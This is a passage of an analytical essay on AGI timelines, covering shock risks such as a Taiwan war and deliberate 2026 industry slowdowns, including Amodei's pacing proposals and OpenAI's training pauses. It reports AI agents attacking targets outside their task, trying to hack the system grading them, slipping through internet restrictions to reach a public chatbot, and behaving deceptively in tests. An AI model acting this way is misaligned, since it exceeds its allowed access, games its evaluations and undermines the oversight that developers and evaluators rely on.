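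The factors are also correlated. The 30% risk of derailment by war applies to futures in which chip production has already grown massively. Much of that production would probably be outside Taiwan, so losing the island would do less harm. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that their estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are today. A war over Taiwan could also cause a depression, so multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each shock overstates the combined risk.

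A delay would not necessarily prevent AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to delay AGI by a few years, which would push it past 2043 if it would otherwise have arrived in 2042, but not if it would have arrived in 2032. They assumed that AGI, if it arrived by 2043, would probably arrive near the end of the period. Forecasters who expect it by 2030 would therefore need to adjust the 30% estimate before using it.

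### From twenty years to four

A risk over a long period can be converted to a short one by assuming that it is the same every year. If P is the chance over N years, the chance over n years is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(n/N)

For a war with a 30% chance over twenty years, this gives 1 − 0.7^(4/20), or about 7% over four.

| Cause of derailment | Over 20 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 7% |
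| Pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Severe depression | 5% | 1% |
| At least one of the three | 40% | 10% |

Shocks matter less in a three-to-five-year forecast than in a longer one, mainly because there is less time for one to happen. A shock late in the period also does little damage, because installed chips keep running and a crash takes a year or more to reduce deliveries of new ones. For example, a shock in mid-2029 can hardly stop AI that was due that December.

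However, smaller delays matter more when the deadline is near. A two-year delay would make a forecast for the end of 2029 fail if the AI was due at any time in 2028 or 2029, but it would make a forecast for 2043 fail only if the AI was due in the last two years before that deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted only shocks bad enough to push AGI past 2043, so their converted figures leave out many milder ones that could make a three-year forecast fail. Amodei's 5% also leaves out milder shocks, because it covers only those that would delay AI by a decade.

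A constant rate is also misleading when the risk is known to vary. If the risk of war over Taiwan is 1% in 2027 and 4% in each of the next two years, the three-year total is about 9%, while the constant rate gives 5%. A market crash is more likely when shares are expensive and debts are growing, as they are now, than in an average year. A constant rate is more reasonable for pandemics, unless AI makes it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

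The chance of a serious shock before the end of 2029 is about one in four, combining a 10% risk from Taiwan, a 15–20% risk of an investment slump and a few per cent from everything else, and allowing for some overlap. The chance of a shock that starts early enough to matter is perhaps 15%. If such a shock halved a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by then, the overall forecast would fall to between 55% and 56%.

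## Deliberate slowdowns by companies and governments

In 2026, two leading AI companies began to hold back some of their own work, and their chief executives called for limits on the whole industry. Wars and market crashes, by contrast, would slow AI against the companies' wishes.

### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that July.

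Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that as late as January 2026, Amodei still believed a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

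Amodei reversed that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Days earlier, the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning that companies might lose control of their AI. One of Amodei's two reasons is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

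Amodei's other reason is the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
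- **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic has committed only to embedded evaluators. They don't slow development by themselves, but without them nobody could check a later promise to slow down. Amodei says that pacing would let companies keep training models, but they would take the time to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

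Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Musk also agreed and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry standards body.

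The investor David Sacks and Karpf (2026) both questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and asked why the industry should police itself. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already begun to slow down right after the Hugging Face attack, when it stopped its best models from working on research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It then let the jobs resume one by one. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

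OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Altman still expected a new model soon and said the hold would affect later releases.

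The second pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent working on a training task found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more persistent than its predecessor but also more deceptive in tests, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

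Neither pause visibly slowed progress. Together they lasted about 25 days. At its recent rate of 22 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the field would gain 1.5 points in that time, which is too little to detect when new models arrive months apart. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the best public score. OpenAI's internal measure of pretraining also improved steeply in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI says its new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Other models used most of the computing power that Astra lost in August. In the same months, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

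The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If that applied to all its work, the same chips would do about 17% less work. For a company whose computing power quadruples each year, that would be a one-time loss of nearly seven weeks' growth.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move or add more than 100 others, including people who led capabilities work. Losing those people could slow capability research for longer than six weeks. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic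 can drop them.

### What stands in the way

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta, which was speeding up. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff in September that he wanted rivals to join a voluntary pause. Lawfare reports that one leading developer has publicly said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Conditional promises like this can leave every company waiting for the others to slow down first.

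A joint pause could also violate antitrust law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to hold back products could fall into the stricter category. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing.

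Amodei therefore asked the government for an antitrust waiver, while Altman said that companies needn't wait for one. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from forming a secret cartel, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be careful. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Guidance would be quicker than an exemption from Congress, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

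China is the hardest obstacle because American law doesn't bind its developers. If only American companies slow down, each month of delay shortens their lead by a month. With a six-month lead, they could work at half speed for a year before Chinese developers caught up. Amodei's extra year or two would need a longer lead or slower Chinese progress, so he combines pacing with export controls on chips, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. The two governments have since moved slightly closer. In November, after talks with Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has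 a new front* (2026).

Investors put the most pressure on the company that is behind. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu reports that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's investors seem to have tolerated its delay, since the shares were still well above their offer price four days after the announcement. Rules that applied to every company would remove much of the pressure, because investors could not move to a faster competitor.

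Companies also need some way to check on one another. Liu quotes online commenters who suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could hardly tell the difference, but evaluators embedded in the company could. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

### A speed gauge for AI

A limit on progress also needs a measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

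L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they have better ways to monitor AI.

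He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, so developers would have to choose a limit without knowing what abilities models would gain beyond it. Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all the development of reasoning models. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Perplexity could serve as one of several measures, but a company limited only by perplexity could keep improving its models in other ways.

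### Proposals that would bind

Amodei no longer thinks voluntary standards are enough. In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, he outlines a law that would apply only to the leading developers. They would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Regulators could also stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

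The most original part is a speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Today this would slow research only slightly, because staff could keep using the previous model. For example, if a new model arrives every six months and makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and its predecessor made it 1.4 times as fast, a 90-day wait for each model would set research back about one month a year. The rule would slow progress most in the runaway case that worries Amodei. If AI could build a better successor by itself in one month, the wait would stretch each generation from one month to four.

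In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safeguards improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* criticises the plan for relying on agreement between companies without naming a verifier or a penalty. However, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development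 should slow or stop.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would delay superintelligence for as long as it stayed in force, but it might barely affect when AGI arrives, depending on which systems it banned. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project has also published a plan for a managed slowdown, *AI 2040*.

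None of these limits is law yet. The companies have agreed to set safety standards under the White House Accords, as Altman noted in November, but they can still choose how fast to develop AI.

### How much delay each would add

If every leading company works at a fraction v of its normal pace for a time T, a milestone that lies beyond the end of that period arrives later by

delay = T × (1 − v)

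A year at half pace would therefore delay progress by six months. If chip deliveries continued during the slowdown, companies could use the accumulated chips once the limits ended and recover up to about 31% of the lost progress. Effective compute now doubles about 6.5 times a year, on METR's central estimate, and two of those doublings come from added computing power (2 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 31%).

| Slowdown by all leading companies | Delay | Delay if chips keep arriving |
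|---|---|---|
| Full stop for 25 days, the length of OpenAI's two pauses | 25 days | 17 days |
| Full stop for six weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Half pace for a year | 6 months | 4 months |
| Binding agreement, quarter pace for two years | 18 months | 12 months |
| Binding agreement, quarter pace for four years | 3 years | 2 years |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because companies need time to plan larger training runs and might order fewer chips if they couldn't use them fully. No proposal specifies the pace or length of the binding agreements, so those values are invented.

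The table's figures also apply only if everyone takes part. If one of two equally advanced companies pauses, the first AGI may not arrive any later, because the other company builds it on schedule. OpenAI's real pauses therefore probably delayed the field by less than 17 days.

More pauses of a few weeks seem very likely, as companies now stop work when a model misbehaves badly enough, but these pauses hardly affect a forecast for 2029. There is perhaps a one in four chance that the leading American companies will slow down by the equivalent of a year at half pace by then. Their chief executives are asking for something like this, but the president has opposed a slowdown and nobody has agreed on a threshold. A binding agreement that included China looks much less likely, perhaps one in 20. These probabilities are judgements, and a serious accident could quickly raise both.

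### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. If people believe a warning that it is close, they may demand restraint, which could delay AGI and make the forecast wrong. Amodei's essay is an attempt to bring about such restraint. The same warning can also speed up development. A government that thinks the winner of the race will dominate the world has a reason to spend more and regulate less, and a forecast of AGI by 2028 helps companies raise the money to build it.

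A simple equation shows what this does to an honest forecaster. Let p₀ be the chance of AGI by some date if nobody reacts to the forecast, f the published probability, and a the strength of the reaction. The real chance is then

p = p₀ − a × f

Suppose the chance of transformative AI is 60% if no forecast is published (p₀), and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by 0.2 points (a). Publishing a 60% forecast would prompt enough restraint to lower the chance to 48%, making the forecast wrong. The only figure that remains true after publication is p₀ / (1 + a), which here is 50%. If the forecast mainly intensifies the race, a is negative, and at −0.1 that figure rises to about 67%. Nobody has measured a, and even its sign is uncertain. The 2023 letter suggests that a was close to zero then, and the events of 2026 suggest that warnings now have some effect, although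 the hacking incidents probably did more than any forecast to change minds.

Deliberate slowdowns make a missed forecast hard to interpret. Suppose someone is evenly split between a fast view, on which AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a slow view, on which the chance is 10%. If AGI doesn't arrive and no one deliberately slowed down, the probability of the fast view falls from 50% to 18%. If a deliberate slowdown had halved both chances, the same miss would lower it only to 39%. The slowdown might even be evidence for the fast view, because companies are more likely to hold back when progress alarms them.

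Forecasters who make their dates conditional on no slowdown could blame every miss on one. The delays in the table limit that excuse. Pauses like OpenAI's can explain a miss of a few weeks, and a year at half pace can explain about six months, but neither can explain why a system forecast for 2027 still doesn't exist in 2030. Forecasters could also say in advance what would count as a slowdown and how many months they would allow for it.
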